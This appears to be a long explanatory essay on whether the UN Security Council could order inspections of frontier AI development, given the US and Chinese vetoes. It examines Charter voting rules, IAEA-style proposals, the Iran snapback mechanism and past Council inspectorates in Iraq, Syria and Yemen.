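# UN Security Council inspection of AI and the vetoes of the United States and China

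## The Security Council, the veto and the argument about AI

The United Nations Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Its decisions can bind every UN member state, and it has sent inspectors into countries to look for weapons. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and have a veto: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States and China also host most frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Council is one of very few bodies that can order an inspection a state does not want, but either country could veto an order to inspect its own AI development.

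On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told an open debate of the Security Council that states should work toward a shared framework for managing AI risk, backed by credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A day earlier, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he had asked states to develop such a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It is still undecided who would carry out the oversight and on whose authority.

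### How the Council decides

Chapter V of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, sets the Council's rules on membership and voting. Under Article 23, the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the ten non-permanent members for two-year terms. Article 27 gives each Council member one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members, while all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". This phrase in Article 27(3) is the source of the veto. If a permanent member votes no on a non-procedural matter, the draft fails, even if the other fourteen members vote yes.

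A permanent member that dislikes a draft but can accept it may abstain instead of vetoing it and let it pass, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* gives an extreme case from 2020, when the Council adopted resolution 2504 with only one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining.

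Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. The requirement does not extend to Chapter VII, which contains the Council's coercive powers, so a permanent member can veto a coercive measure aimed at itself. The great powers wanted that protection. *Living with the Veto* (Security Council Report, 2026) quotes a 1945 statement by the governments sponsoring the Charter that the permanent members could not be expected to take on duties under a decision "in which they had not concurred". Removing the veto would take a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

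The Council is worth the trouble because all UN members agree, under Article 25, to accept and carry out its decisions. Its strongest decisions are those under Chapter VII. To make one, the Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications, or take military action under Article 42.

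The Charter defines none of the three triggers. A commentary in The National (2026) argues that what counts as a threat therefore depends in practice on what suits the permanent members, since any of them can veto the finding. The text allows the Council to decide that a particular AI project threatens the peace, but the Council has hardly begun to work out when it would do so. *Aware but Unwired*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of AI for Article 39 among the Council's underdeveloped areas.

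Article 41 does not list inspection among its measures, but its list is only illustrative ("These may include"). Article 29 lets the Council set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. An inspection body with binding powers therefore requires a finding under Article 39, an order that the state must obey under Article 25, and an organ created under Article 29. The duty to obey falls on states, so a Council decision affects a company that trains AI models mainly through the government of the country where it operates.

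### Who does the checking

The Council's strongest instrument is an inspectorate, which it creates by resolution to verify facts on site in a state or on the state's traffic. The best-known example is the UN Special Commission, which the Council created in 1991 after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles.

A panel of experts has much weaker powers. It is a small team, appointed under a Council resolution, that reports on breaches of sanctions and has no right to enter sites. The panel on North Korea, which the Council set up in 2009, could not demand to see a warehouse. It worked from material such as shipping records, satellite images and information from governments, and could use these to report that a banned cargo had probably reached a North Korean port.

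A state accepts treaty-based inspection by joining a treaty or signing an agreement with an agency. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), for example, needs no Council vote to send inspectors to a state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the state agreed to admit them when it joined. The Council can create an inspectorate that doesn't need the consent of the state it inspects, but only if none of the five permanent members vetoes it.

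### The IAEA model and the road back to the Council

Most plans for international AI inspection start from treaty-based inspection, and their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and limit its military use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the IAEA's safeguards, its system of inspections and material checks, as the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces the proposal for an AI equivalent to mid-2023, when academics, companies and public figures including Guterres and the Pope took it up. Versions differ, but in Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, a key ingredient is that the agency would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect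 them, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium.

The analogy has many critics, and Belfield sorts their objections into three. The first is that states do not agree on how dangerous frontier AI is, and he replies that testing models will produce the missing evidence. The second is that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software, and he replies that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of visible hardware and electricity. The third is that the IAEA has itself failed, and he replies that most assessments of it are favourable.

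The reply about hardware is incomplete. Inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that while tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, they cannot prove that it lacks one. An AI inspectorate might be able to say how much computing power a developer used and still be unsure what the resulting model can do.

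Enforcement, which the critics doubt, depends on the Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA handles a suspected breach. Inspectors report to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the Security Council if it believes the state is breaking its obligations. The IAEA has no power to punish anyone, but the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. In 2002 an opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in Iran. The IAEA inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the Council. Sanctions and long negotiations followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and wider inspections.

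Any agency that depends on states' consent needs something like this last step, because a state can withdraw its consent. The IAEA verifies compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but a party may leave the treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. The Council's orders bind a state whether or not it still agrees to them.

Several AI proposals borrow the arrangement. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a first breach leads to mandatory repairs and closer monitoring, while serious or repeated breaches go to a multilateral enforcement body that mirrors the IAEA's route to the Council. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence, lists an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that states should normally try before resorting to sabotage or military strikes. The draft justifies those strikes as self-defence and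 does not require the Council's approval for them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear route through the Council and suggests penalties for AI that could work without a Council vote, such as revoking licences to use computing power.

If a plan ends in referral to the Security Council, a permanent member can veto the penalty, even if the inspectors did their work without asking the Council for anything. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of Syria. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but stricter enforcement stalled in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support. Syria was a protected state, meaning one for which at least one permanent member is willing to cast a veto.

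### The argument in premises

The case against relying on the Council for AI inspection can be set out in four lines:

1. The Council has inspected only defeated or isolated states.
2. Frontier AI is concentrated in two states, the United States and China, and both have a veto.
3. A state with a veto will not vote to be inspected against its will.
4. Therefore, Council-created inspection cannot reach the leading AI developers.

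The conclusion depends only on the concentration of AI in the United States and China and on their vetoes, not on whom the Council has inspected in the past. That history is relevant to how far the problem extends. If the Council has never inspected a state protected by a permanent member, it is unlikely to inspect the permanent members' allies. Several of the countries best placed to build advanced AI after the United States and China are American allies, and two of them, France and the United Kingdom, have their own vetoes.

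The historical claim would be false if even one resolution had given inspectors a right of entry into an undefeated state that a permanent member was prepared to defend. Testing the claim means listing the inspectorates the Council has created and checking, for each, whether the state was defeated or isolated and how the permanent members voted. Isolation has to be judged from the state's position before the vote, because the claim is circular if the only evidence of isolation is that nobody vetoed the inspection.

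Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call the United States and China the centres of most frontier AI development. Shares of AI chips, the location of data centres and the nationality of the companies that train the best models are all ways to test that description. These measures may disagree, because an American company can train a model on chips in another country. The two countries' lead over everyone else also matters. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next closest actor would probably take a couple of years. If other countries were much closer behind, the claim that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China would be weaker, even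 if those two kept most of the chips.

The claim about voting is close to true by definition, because it includes the words "against its will". Evidence could overturn only the assumption behind it, that Washington and Beijing will remain unwilling. The relevant evidence is whether a permanent member has ever voted for, or abstained on, a resolution that opened its own territory to inspectors, and what inspection the five have accepted by other routes. The assumption looks safe for now. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the permanent members lack the consensus needed for even a dedicated Council body on AI, let alone one with inspectors.

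The argument supports the conclusion that the Security Council cannot force inspections on the United States or China, but either country could still consent to them. The United States and Russia both have vetoes, yet each let the other's inspectors into its nuclear weapons sites under the START arms-reduction treaties. Scher and colleagues propose something comparable for AI. Under their draft agreement, training runs above a set amount of computing would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The agreement's governing council would start with the United States and China as its only members, and either could block decisions. The proposal does not depend on the Security Council's power to compel states, but it has other serious weaknesses. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not exist today, and consent can be withdrawn, as when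 Russia halted START inspections in August 2022.

Someone who accepts the argument could draw either of two rival conclusions. One is that the Council is irrelevant to AI oversight. If the gravest risks come from the most capable models, and those models are in countries the Council cannot force to admit inspectors, then inspecting everyone else does not reduce the main danger. It would also repeat a grievance from the nuclear order, in which the five permanent members keep their nuclear weapons while other states must do without.

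The other conclusion is that the Council is useful, but only against smaller developers and non-state actors. A smaller developer here is a state other than the United States or China, or a company based in such a state, that trains advanced AI models. A non-state actor is a person, group or company not acting under the lawful authority of a state. On this view, limits on the United States and China would not last long if a third country could overtake them, so they might both want inspectors sent there, and neither would then have a reason to use its veto. The resolution would still need nine votes and no veto from France, Russia or the United Kingdom.

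## How one negative vote stops an inspection body

A Security Council inspectorate for AI would send staff into data centres to count the chips, check how much computing power each training run used, and report any run above an agreed limit. For it to work in a state that does not want it there, the Council would have to find a threat to the peace, create the inspectorate, settle its access rights and budget, accept its findings, punish breaches and renew its mandate. One resolution can cover several of these steps, but almost all of them are non-procedural decisions, so any permanent member would have several chances to veto the project.

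### Setting up the inspectorate

The Council would begin with a draft resolution under Article 39, which might say that secret training of very capable models is a threat to international peace. If the United States or China voted against it, the Council could not order anything under Chapter VII.

In April 2026 the Council voted on a finding of this kind about a much more tangible danger, Iran's blocking of the Strait of Hormuz. A draft from Bahrain determined that Iran's attacks and threats against merchant ships were a threat to international peace, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Gulf-led Security Council Resolution on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, as Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports. A veto of a finding about AI would be easier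 to defend, because the finding would rest partly on forecasts of what a model might do.

The Council would also have to write the limit that inspectors check, because no treaty limits the size of AI training runs. A permanent member might veto that limit. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a draft by the United States and Japan that mainly restated an existing treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, although the treaty already bound Russia. Thirteen members voted for the draft and one abstained, according to SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025). A limit on AI training would impose a new obligation on the United States and China, which have accepted no such limit. The NYU Center on International Cooperation expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist rules on it.

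A permanent member can also weaken the inspectors' access rights without voting no. It might offer to abstain if the drafters exempt military sites or require inspectors to give a month's notice before each visit. The other members then have to decide whether a weak inspectorate is better than none.

The budget is the only step where the veto does not apply. Under Article 17 of the Charter, the General Assembly approves UN spending, which requires a two-thirds majority. But the United States and China, the two largest contributors, together owe roughly two-fifths of the regular budget, and either could pay late or withhold money. Security Council Report notes that the UN is already in a financial crisis that is cutting into peace operations.

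Staffing is even easier to block, because much of the Council's routine business requires consensus, so any of the fifteen members can stop it without a recorded vote. When UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, they formally re-established a panel of experts. A year later the panel still had no members because the Council could not reach the consensus needed to appoint them, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026).

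The same dispute also affected bodies that had nothing to do with Iran. Council members agree on the yearly list of committee chairs as a single package. Russia and China would not accept a list that included the Iran sanctions committee, and the Western members would not accept one without it. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that every sanctions committee and working group therefore went without a chair, for the longest period since the Council began recording these decisions in 1979. The country holding the Council's monthly presidency covered only urgent tasks. China held the presidency in May and chose not to circulate a report on the Iran committee's work, so Colombia circulated it in June. An AI inspectorate that reported to such a committee could have a valid mandate but nobody to receive its reports.

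### From a breach to a penalty

Suppose the inspectorate reports that an American company has trained a model above the limit. The report alone would not oblige anyone to act. The Council would have to accept the finding and demand a remedy, and the United States could veto that decision. Russia did this on 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, when it vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own aggression. Evidence of the invasion was shown on television, whereas evidence about a training run would be technical and probably confidential, so the accused government would have more room to dispute it.

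The best precedent for the penalty stage is *Nicaragua v. United States*. On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contra rebels and by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters, and that it owed Nicaragua compensation. The court's judgments bind the parties, but the court cannot enforce them. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the winning side go to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures to give effect to the judgment.

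Nicaragua did so. The United States vetoed a first draft on 31 July and a second, which called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment, on 28 October. Eleven members voted for the second draft, and France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained. A few days later the General Assembly voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, but it had no power to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government, and never received the compensation.

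The October draft contained no sanctions and called for a permanent member to comply with a ruling that already bound it, made by a court that had heard the evidence. An AI inspectorate's report would carry less legal weight than that ruling, and a draft based on such a report would presumably contain stronger demands.

### When the mandate runs out

The Council usually gives its monitoring bodies an end date, often a year away, so a permanent member can close one by vetoing its renewal and letting the mandate expire. To close a body with an open-ended mandate, that member would need nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

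Russia used this method against the UN sanctions regime for Mali in August 2023 and against the panel of experts on North Korea in March 2024 (United Nations University, *The Veto Initiative*, 2024). Russia and China ended the mandate of the Iran panel in the same way in September 2026. The sanctions on Iran had no end date and remained in effect after the vote (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

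A mission can also lapse even when most members still want some UN presence. On 30 October 2026 the Council considered two drafts on the 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The American draft would have closed the mission in April 2027 and replaced it with a political one that supported Moroccan sovereignty. Russia vetoed it. Russia's draft would have extended the existing mandate for a year, but it got only three votes in favour, with one against and eleven abstentions, so it failed without a veto. The mandate expired the next day, as Lederer (2026) reports in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*.

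An AI inspectorate would be much safer with an open-ended mandate, because any permanent member that supported it could then veto an attempt to close it. The permanent members know this, so a reluctant one could demand an end date in exchange for letting the resolution pass.

### Vetoes on the record and off it

Much of the blocking would probably happen before any vote. Security Council Report describes a "hidden" or "pocket" veto, in which a permanent member's threat to veto a draft keeps it from reaching a vote or forces its sponsors to change it heavily. Researchers find these cases hard to count because a draft leaves a written record only if somebody circulates it as a Council document, and sponsors mostly do that when they expect it to pass.

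The Hormuz draft is an unusually visible case of sponsors weakening a resolution to avoid a veto. The Gulf states had wanted permission to use force to protect shipping, and the sponsors took it out. According to Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, the sponsors weakened the text repeatedly in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, but both countries vetoed it. A sponsor of an AI inspectorate would face the same bargaining, and might well give up before a vote. United Nations University's list of vetoes from May 2022 to August 2026 contains no draft on AI, but this is very weak evidence about whether Washington or Beijing would tolerate one.

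The recorded total through the end of 2025 is 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. Security Council Report breaks it down by member:

| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946–2025 |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 155 |
| United States | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 |
| China | 21 |
| France | 18 |

These figures add up to 318. The other two vetoes, in 1953 and 1996, concerned the choice of Secretary-General and were cast in private meetings whose official record did not name the member responsible. From January to October 2026, Russia and China cast at least five more vetoes on three drafts. Both vetoed the drafts on Hormuz and the Iran panel, and Russia alone vetoed the one on Western Sahara. That brings the total to at least 325 vetoes on 267 drafts and amendments.

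The two countries that host most frontier AI have used the veto differently. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has since used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel. Beijing cast 20 of China's 21 vetoes through 2025, and Taiwan's government, which held the seat until 1971, cast the other. Beijing cast 15 of its 20 from 2007 onward, all alongside Russia. China has seldom had to block a measure aimed at itself, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it would vote on inspectors in its own data centres. France and the United Kingdom last used the veto in December 1989, joining the United States to block a condemnation of the American invasion of Panama.

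### The duty to abstain

Under Article 27(3) of the Charter, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". Council members followed this rule at first. Security Council Report counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 (four by India, three by the United Kingdom and one by Egypt). Compliance later became rare, and one scholar found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina did comply in 1960, when it declined to vote on its complaint that Israel had taken the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

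Russia's vetoes on Ukraine have revived interest in the rule. In the Pact for the Future, a 2024 declaration on reforming international cooperation, UN members called for full adherence to it. Nine states from outside the Council did the same at a Council debate in November 2025, two of them on behalf of larger groups, but no Council member joined them. The legal scholar Akira Kato argues that the duty is still binding because states have never agreed to drop it. The permanent members have an obvious reason not to enforce the rule, since enforcing it against Russia could lead to its use against any of them later.

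Even strict observance of the duty to abstain would do little for AI inspection, because that duty does not cover Chapter VII decisions. The great powers wanted to keep control over coercive measures that might involve their own armed forces. An order to open a data centre against a government's will is a coercive measure, so the accused government may vote on it.

Reviving the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain might allow an inquiry. Article 34, in Chapter VI, lets the Council investigate a dispute or situation that might endanger peace. If China formally accused the United States of dangerous AI development, both would arguably be parties to a dispute and would have to abstain, leaving the decision to the other thirteen members. But Russia, France and the United Kingdom would keep their vetoes. The accused government could also argue that there is no dispute, only a general "situation"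 with no parties, and the Charter defines neither word. Even if the inquiry went ahead, the Council would still lack a Chapter VII order to get its investigators into an American facility.

### Creating a fact-finding body by procedural vote

A sponsor could also try to avoid the veto by presenting the inspectorate as a procedural matter. This argument has some basis in Article 29, which lets the Council create subsidiary bodies and appears in the part of the Charter headed "Procedure". In 1945 the governments sponsoring the Charter also listed the creation of such bodies among the procedural questions.

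The same governments said that an investigation could start a chain of events ending in enforcement, so a decision to investigate should be open to the veto. They also said that if members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, any permanent member could veto treating it as procedural. This allows a "double veto", in which a permanent member first votes against treating a matter as procedural and then votes against the matter itself. The Soviet Union did this in 1948 to stop a subcommittee from hearing evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

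In 1959 the Soviet Union tried to veto a UN inquiry and failed. Laos had accused North Vietnam of aggression and asked the UN for help. The United States, the United Kingdom and France proposed a subcommittee of Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia to examine statements, receive documents and make whatever inquiries it found necessary. The Soviet Union objected that this was an investigation, and so a substantive matter that it could veto. The Council first voted on whether to treat the draft as procedural. Ten of its eleven members at the time voted in favor, and only the Soviet Union voted against. The Council's president that month, an Italian, ruled that the Soviet vote did not count as a veto. The draft then passed by the same margin, and the Soviet Union called the result illegal.

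The subcommittee spent about a month in Laos. It reported that rebels there had received some support from North Vietnam, but that the evidence did not clearly show regular North Vietnamese troops crossing the border. It could work in Laos because the Laotian government wanted it there, but it had no right to enter North Vietnam, the country Laos had accused.

The Council can use procedural decisions to organise its own work, such as by holding a meeting, inviting a speaker or appointing some of its members to gather information. To make a government open a site, it needs a binding order to that government, and such an order is substantive whatever its sponsors call it. An AI subcommittee created by a procedural vote therefore could not force a government to admit it. It could hear from engineers, study satellite pictures of data centres and visit countries that invite it, which would give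 it roughly the powers of a panel of experts.

The Council can still use procedural votes for modest purposes, such as holding a meeting. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop it from discussing the Iran sanctions committee, but they were outvoted 11 to 2, with two abstentions, according to Dawn. The meeting went ahead, but the committee still had no chair.

Nine Council members can use another procedural vote, under "Uniting for Peace", to send a deadlocked question to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Council has done this eight times, most recently over Ukraine in 2022. The Assembly can also act on its own initiative. In 2016, after repeated vetoes on Syria, it created a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. The Assembly could create a similar body for AI, but it cannot oblige a state to let that body in.

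### Amending the Charter

Changing the veto requires an amendment to the UN Charter under Article 108. Two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, or at least 129, must vote for the amendment in the General Assembly. Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it under their own constitutions. The United States Senate or the Chinese legislature could therefore stop a change that every other country wanted.

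Permanent members have ratified Charter amendments that they did not vote for. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. All five permanent members had ratified the change by 1965. But the enlargement did not affect the veto, and an amendment exempting AI inspection from it would take away the protection that the United States and China would most want to keep.

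Some governments have looked for voluntary restraint instead. In 2015 France and Mexico started a pledge for permanent members to hold back their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. France is the only permanent member among its 107 supporters, according to Security Council Report. A broader code of conduct on atrocities has the support of 130 states, including France and the United Kingdom but not the other three permanent members. Since 2022 the General Assembly has also met to debate each veto, unless it is already dealing with the matter in an emergency session. As of August 2026 none of these debates had led to a resolution, according to United Nations University. A pledge not to veto AI inspections would start with much less support than the pledges on atrocities, and the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, have joined neither of those.

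### The reverse veto in the Iran nuclear deal

The most promising design comes from Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in July 2015 to endorse the nuclear deal with Iran. The deal suspended UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore turned the question around, so that the Council would vote on whether to *keep* the sanctions relief. If it failed to adopt a resolution, the old sanctions would return by themselves. This is a reverse veto, and diplomats call the mechanism "snapback". It works on a 30-day clock:

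1. A state that takes part in the deal tells the Council that another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. Any Council member may table a draft to continue the relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
4. If it has not adopted such a draft when the 30 days end, the earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

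France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. South Korea, as Council president, tabled a draft to continue the sanctions relief, which the Council rejected on 19 September, as Iran International reported. Four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the nuclear deal and Resolution 2231 for six months, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). Their draft failed by the same margin. Only Algeria and Pakistan joined them in favour, according to the roll call in Stimson's *UN Security Council rejects China-Russia resolution extending Iran nuclear sanctions relief* (2025). The countdown ended at the start of 28 September, the evening of the 27th in New York.

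Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so they would have failed even if no member had a veto. The Council has therefore never faced the design's hardest case, in which most members want to keep the relief but a single permanent member restores the penalties by voting no.

Russia and China refused to accept the outcome. Russia's envoy denied that any snapback had happened or would happen (RFE/RL, 2025). Both governments say that the three European states had not validly started the process, and that all UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. China also points out that the United States had abandoned the deal (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). *Security Council divisions deepen over 1737 Committee and the snapback dispute* (Sharma, 2026) explains the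 American and European view that the Council restored the sanctions when it rejected the September draft. A United Nations transcript from March 2026 records the British position that six earlier resolutions are back in force.

No court is likely to settle this. The Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but it has done so only once, in 1970, and Russia and China could try to veto the request.

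The reverse veto brought the sanctions back for the states that recognise them, but it could not provide anything that needed a new decision. When the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told RFE/RL that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts. The snapback failed that test, because as of September 2026 the revived sanctions committee had no chair and no experts, according to The National (2026).

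### Could a permanent member bind itself in advance?

Suppose the United States and China both voted for an AI resolution that let inspectors visit their data centres. If a participant reported a serious breach, a fixed list of penalties would begin after 30 days unless the Council voted to cancel them. This resolution could probably bind both countries legally, because Article 25 of the UN Charter makes no exception for permanent members and both would have given the concurring vote the Charter requires. The United States could not later veto the penalties, because they would need no further vote. It also could not repeal the resolution alone, because China could veto the repeal.

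This is stronger than a promise not to use the veto, because a government could break such a promise when the vote came, and its negative vote would presumably still count. As early as 1946, the United States proposed in its Baruch Plan for atomic energy that great powers give up their veto over penalties.

Automatic sanctions would still need a first vote to create them, and the United States or China could veto it. All five permanent members voted for Resolution 2231, but its penalties applied to Iran. No permanent member has voted for automatic UN sanctions on itself. The Council could also suspend and restore a full set of Iran sanctions it had adopted between 2006 and 2010. For AI, American and Chinese diplomats would have to write new penalties against their own countries.

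The trigger would also be a problem. Under Resolution 2231, a participant needs only to *believe* that there is a serious breach, without having to prove it. That suited Western governments in dealing with Iran, but the same rule would let the United States or China start the process against the other during a trade dispute. Requiring a finding by the inspectors first could prevent this, but both governments would then fight over who appoints the inspectors. If the Council had to approve the finding, either government could veto it.

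Penalties would also be hard to remove. If China brought them into force against the United States, lifting them would take a new resolution, which China could veto. An American negotiator would therefore probably insist that the penalties expire after a set time or end when the inspectors certify that the breach is over.

Some weaknesses in the Iran arrangement are easier to fix. The resolution could let the Secretary-General appoint the inspectors, so no Council member could block them. It could omit an end date and fund the work through a separate account that participants pay into in advance. The original text would have to include all of this, because the United States or China could veto later improvements once their relations worsened.

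Even then, the penalties would work only if other states applied them. Russia and China have shown that a permanent member can deny that a snapback took place and carry on as before. If the United States did the same over AI, its allies and trading partners would have to choose between enforcing the resolution and protecting their relations with Washington. The Council could not realistically authorise force against a nuclear power.

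The reverse veto also cannot get inspectors into a building, although it can make penalties automatic. If American guards turned the inspectors away, the penalties might begin 30 days later, but the inspectors would still not know what the company had trained.

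## Which states the Council has inspected, and how the inspections ended

The case against the Security Council begins with the claim that it has inspected only defeated or isolated states. We can test this against six inspection bodies: three that worked in Iraq after the Gulf War, two that worked in Syria during its civil war, and one that checks ships bound for Yemen. Iraq fits the claim, but Syria fits poorly because Russia was already using vetoes to defend it when the inspectors came. Yemen fits even less well because its government asked for the inspections.

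### Which bodies count

A body counts as a Council-created inspectorate if a Council resolution created it or assigned its task, and if its staff could enter sites or board ships to look for weapons or banned cargo.

This rule leaves out ceasefire observers, such as the UN mission in Georgia. Russia ended that mission in June 2009, after nearly 16 years, by vetoing a two-week extension, the United Nations reported. The rule also leaves out criminal investigators, such as the commission that the Council sent to Lebanon in 2005 after a bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. It excludes the UN monitors who confirmed from 2014 that aid lorries entering Syria carried only aid. The Council has let governments search ships off Libya for weapons, but it created no body of its own to do so.

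This section excludes Iran because its inspections were treaty-based, meaning the inspectors' right to enter Iranian sites came from agreements that Iran had accepted. This is the hardest exclusion to justify, because the Council asked the IAEA in Resolution 2231 to verify Iran's side of the 2015 nuclear deal.

A looser rule would make the historical claim look worse. Lebanon in 2005 was neither defeated nor isolated, and its government accepted the commission.

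The Yemen mechanism barely qualifies as a Council inspection, because the Secretary-General set it up at the Yemeni government's request. It is included because its inspectors check ships' cargo for compliance with the arms embargo that the Council had imposed in Resolution 2216.

The votes in the table give members in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Body | Resolution and vote | Target | Did the target consent? | Possible protector | How it ended |
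|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), 1991 | 687 (1991), 12–1–2 | Iraq | Yes, as a ceasefire term | Soviet Union, which voted yes | Staff left in December 1998; UNMOVIC took over a year later |
| IAEA Action Team, 1991 | 687 (1991), 12–1–2 | Iraq | Yes, as a ceasefire term | Soviet Union, which voted yes | Council closed it in June 2007, 14–0–1 |
| UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), 1999 | 1284 (1999), 11–0–4 | Iraq | Not until 2002 | China, France and Russia, which abstained | Staff left in March 2003; Council closed it in June 2007, 14–0–1 |
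| Joint mission with the OPCW, 2013 | 2118 (2013), 15–0–0 | Syria | Yes, under threat of American strikes | Russia, which voted yes | Finished its work in September 2014 |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 | 2235 (2015), 15–0–0 | Syria, including armed groups there | It admitted investigators but rejected their findings | Russia, which voted yes | Russian vetoes in October and November 2017 |
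| UN Verification and Inspection Mechanism, 2016 | 2216 (2015), 14–0–1 | Ships bound for rebel-held ports in Yemen | The government asked for it | None needed; Russia abstained on the embargo | No Council vote has ended it |

### Iraq

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. On 3 April the Council passed Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire and made disarmament a condition for ending the embargo on Iraqi oil. The Soviet Union voted for the resolution, although it had been Iraq's main arms supplier and the two countries had a friendship treaty. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*. UNSCOM worked alongside an IAEA Action Team, which dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme.

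An exchange of letters that May allowed UNSCOM's inspectors to travel anywhere in Iraq without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record, interview people, install monitoring equipment and take samples abroad for analysis, according to the United Nations. Similar powers in a data centre would let inspectors read the logs of training runs, question engineers and fit meters to the hardware. By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had sent more than 250 missions. UNSCOM cost $25–30 million a year in cash, which Iraq ultimately had to pay, and governments lent aircraft, equipment and staff worth about twice as much.

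Iraq still hid a great deal. In April 1991 it declared that it had no biological weapons programme, and it kept up that story until 1995. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying nuclear equipment. UNSCOM took four years to uncover the biological programme, even though Iraq had been defeated and was under embargo. The files that make up a trained AI model would be much easier to move and conceal than a weapons plant.

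Iraq's cooperation with UNSCOM broke down in 1998. UNSCOM withdrew that December, just before the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq, and the Iraqi government refused to let it back in. American newspapers then reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. AI companies and their governments would also worry about spying by inspectors who could see their most valuable trade secrets.

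The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999. Nobody voted against the resolution, but China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, according to a United Nations release (1999). The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* calls the text a compromise between the United States and the United Kingdom, which wanted Iraq to finish disarming, and France and Russia, which wanted to lift the economic sanctions. American diplomats softened the draft to meet French and Russian concerns, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy.

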